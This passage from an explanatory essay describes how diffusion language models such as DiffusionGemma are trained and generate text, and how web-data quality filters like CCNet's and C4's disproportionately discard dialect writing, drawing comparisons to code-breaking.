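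Diffusion language models take this further. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA MoE v2*, describe the usual kind. For each training text, the program picks a number t between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a blank with probability t. The network sees the whole damaged text, on both sides of each blank, and the loss is

(1/t) × the sum, over the blanks, of −log P(original token given the damaged text).

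Suppose a text has eight tokens, t is 1/4 and two tokens are hidden. If the network gives the right tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, encoding them takes 1 and 2 bits. Dividing the total of 3 bits by 1/4 gives 12, an estimate of the bits needed for all eight tokens. Averaged over many choices of t and of hidden tokens, this loss is never lower than the true number of bits the model needs to encode the text, so training still amounts to compression.

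According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma damages text by replacing some tokens with others drawn at random from a vocabulary of 262,000, instead of with blanks. The network estimates the probability of each original token given the damaged text, just as Shannon's cryptanalyst estimates the probability of each possible message given a ciphertext. Unlike a model that writes from left to right, a diffusion model has a channel model, but the developers designed the noise, so nobody has to learn it.

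DiffusionGemma generates text by starting with 256 random tokens and revising them all together, in about 12 passes on average. The random tokens do not hide an original text. In the developers' illustration, "blue moon" becomes "dark cloud" and then "red sunset", and many other results would have been just as good. Booth's objection that a text has no unique translation is therefore not a problem for this method.

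This approach is attractive because it is fast. DiffusionGemma produces about 1,500 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip. The speed comes with more mistakes, because the choices it makes at the same moment in different places can clash. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, say that its output is worse than that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model it came from. A model that Zhu and colleagues trained from scratch on 23.5 trillion tokens came close to the left-to-right model Qwen3 on several tests, with about 65 per cent as much training text. Most language models still write one token at a time, as Dieleman (2026) acknowledges in *Continuous diffusion language models*. The DiffusionGemma team traces its random replacements to BERT, so the resemblance to code-breaking is probably a coincidence.

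### Whose writing counts as noise

Before any of this training, developers discard much of the text they have collected from the web. A good deal of it is plainly useless, such as spam and lists of menu buttons, but they need a rule for sorting the rest. For CCNet (2019), Guillaume Wenzek and colleagues at Facebook trained an n-gram model on Wikipedia and sorted web pages by their perplexity under it. Knight's group had used perplexity to find the language of a ciphertext. It was a good test there because the right answer had to be ordinary text in one of the candidate languages, but a web page need not resemble Wikipedia to be worth keeping.

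OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 favoured pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and other selected sources. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. It tended to give higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Comparing school newspapers holds the type of writing roughly constant, but subject matter or better proofreading could explain some of the gap. They also found that the filter's scores did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary prizes.

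Cruder filters can do more damage. For its C4 collection, Google dropped every page that contained a word on a list of mostly sexual or offensive terms. Jesse Dodge and colleagues found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) that this removed 42 per cent of the pages a classifier had labelled as African American English and 32 per cent of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent for white-aligned English. The labels are rough, but the gap is large. Li Lucy and colleagues found in *AboutMe* (2024) that programs meant to pick out English pages can miss English from some parts of the world.

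Developers can reply, with good evidence, that filtering works. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Shayne Longpre and colleagues trained models with and without the pages that a quality classifier scored lowest. The filtered models did better on nearly all of their tests, despite training on less text. But such tests are mostly in standard English, so they could hardly detect worse performance for people who write differently. Developers could keep filtering and test on other dialects as well to check for this.

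Code-breaking is little to blame for these filters. A developer needs only a sample of approved text and a way to measure how closely other text resembles it, and would probably have thought of both without Weaver. Even without filters, any statistical model predicts a dialect badly if it has seen little of it. The noisy-channel rule is also not to blame when *tu* and *vous* both become "you", since neural translators, which have no channel model, have the same trouble. The rule does assume that an unusual sentence is a damaged copy of a usual one. A program that uses only frequency will rate "he be working" as improbable, but only a program built to recover a hidden original will change it.
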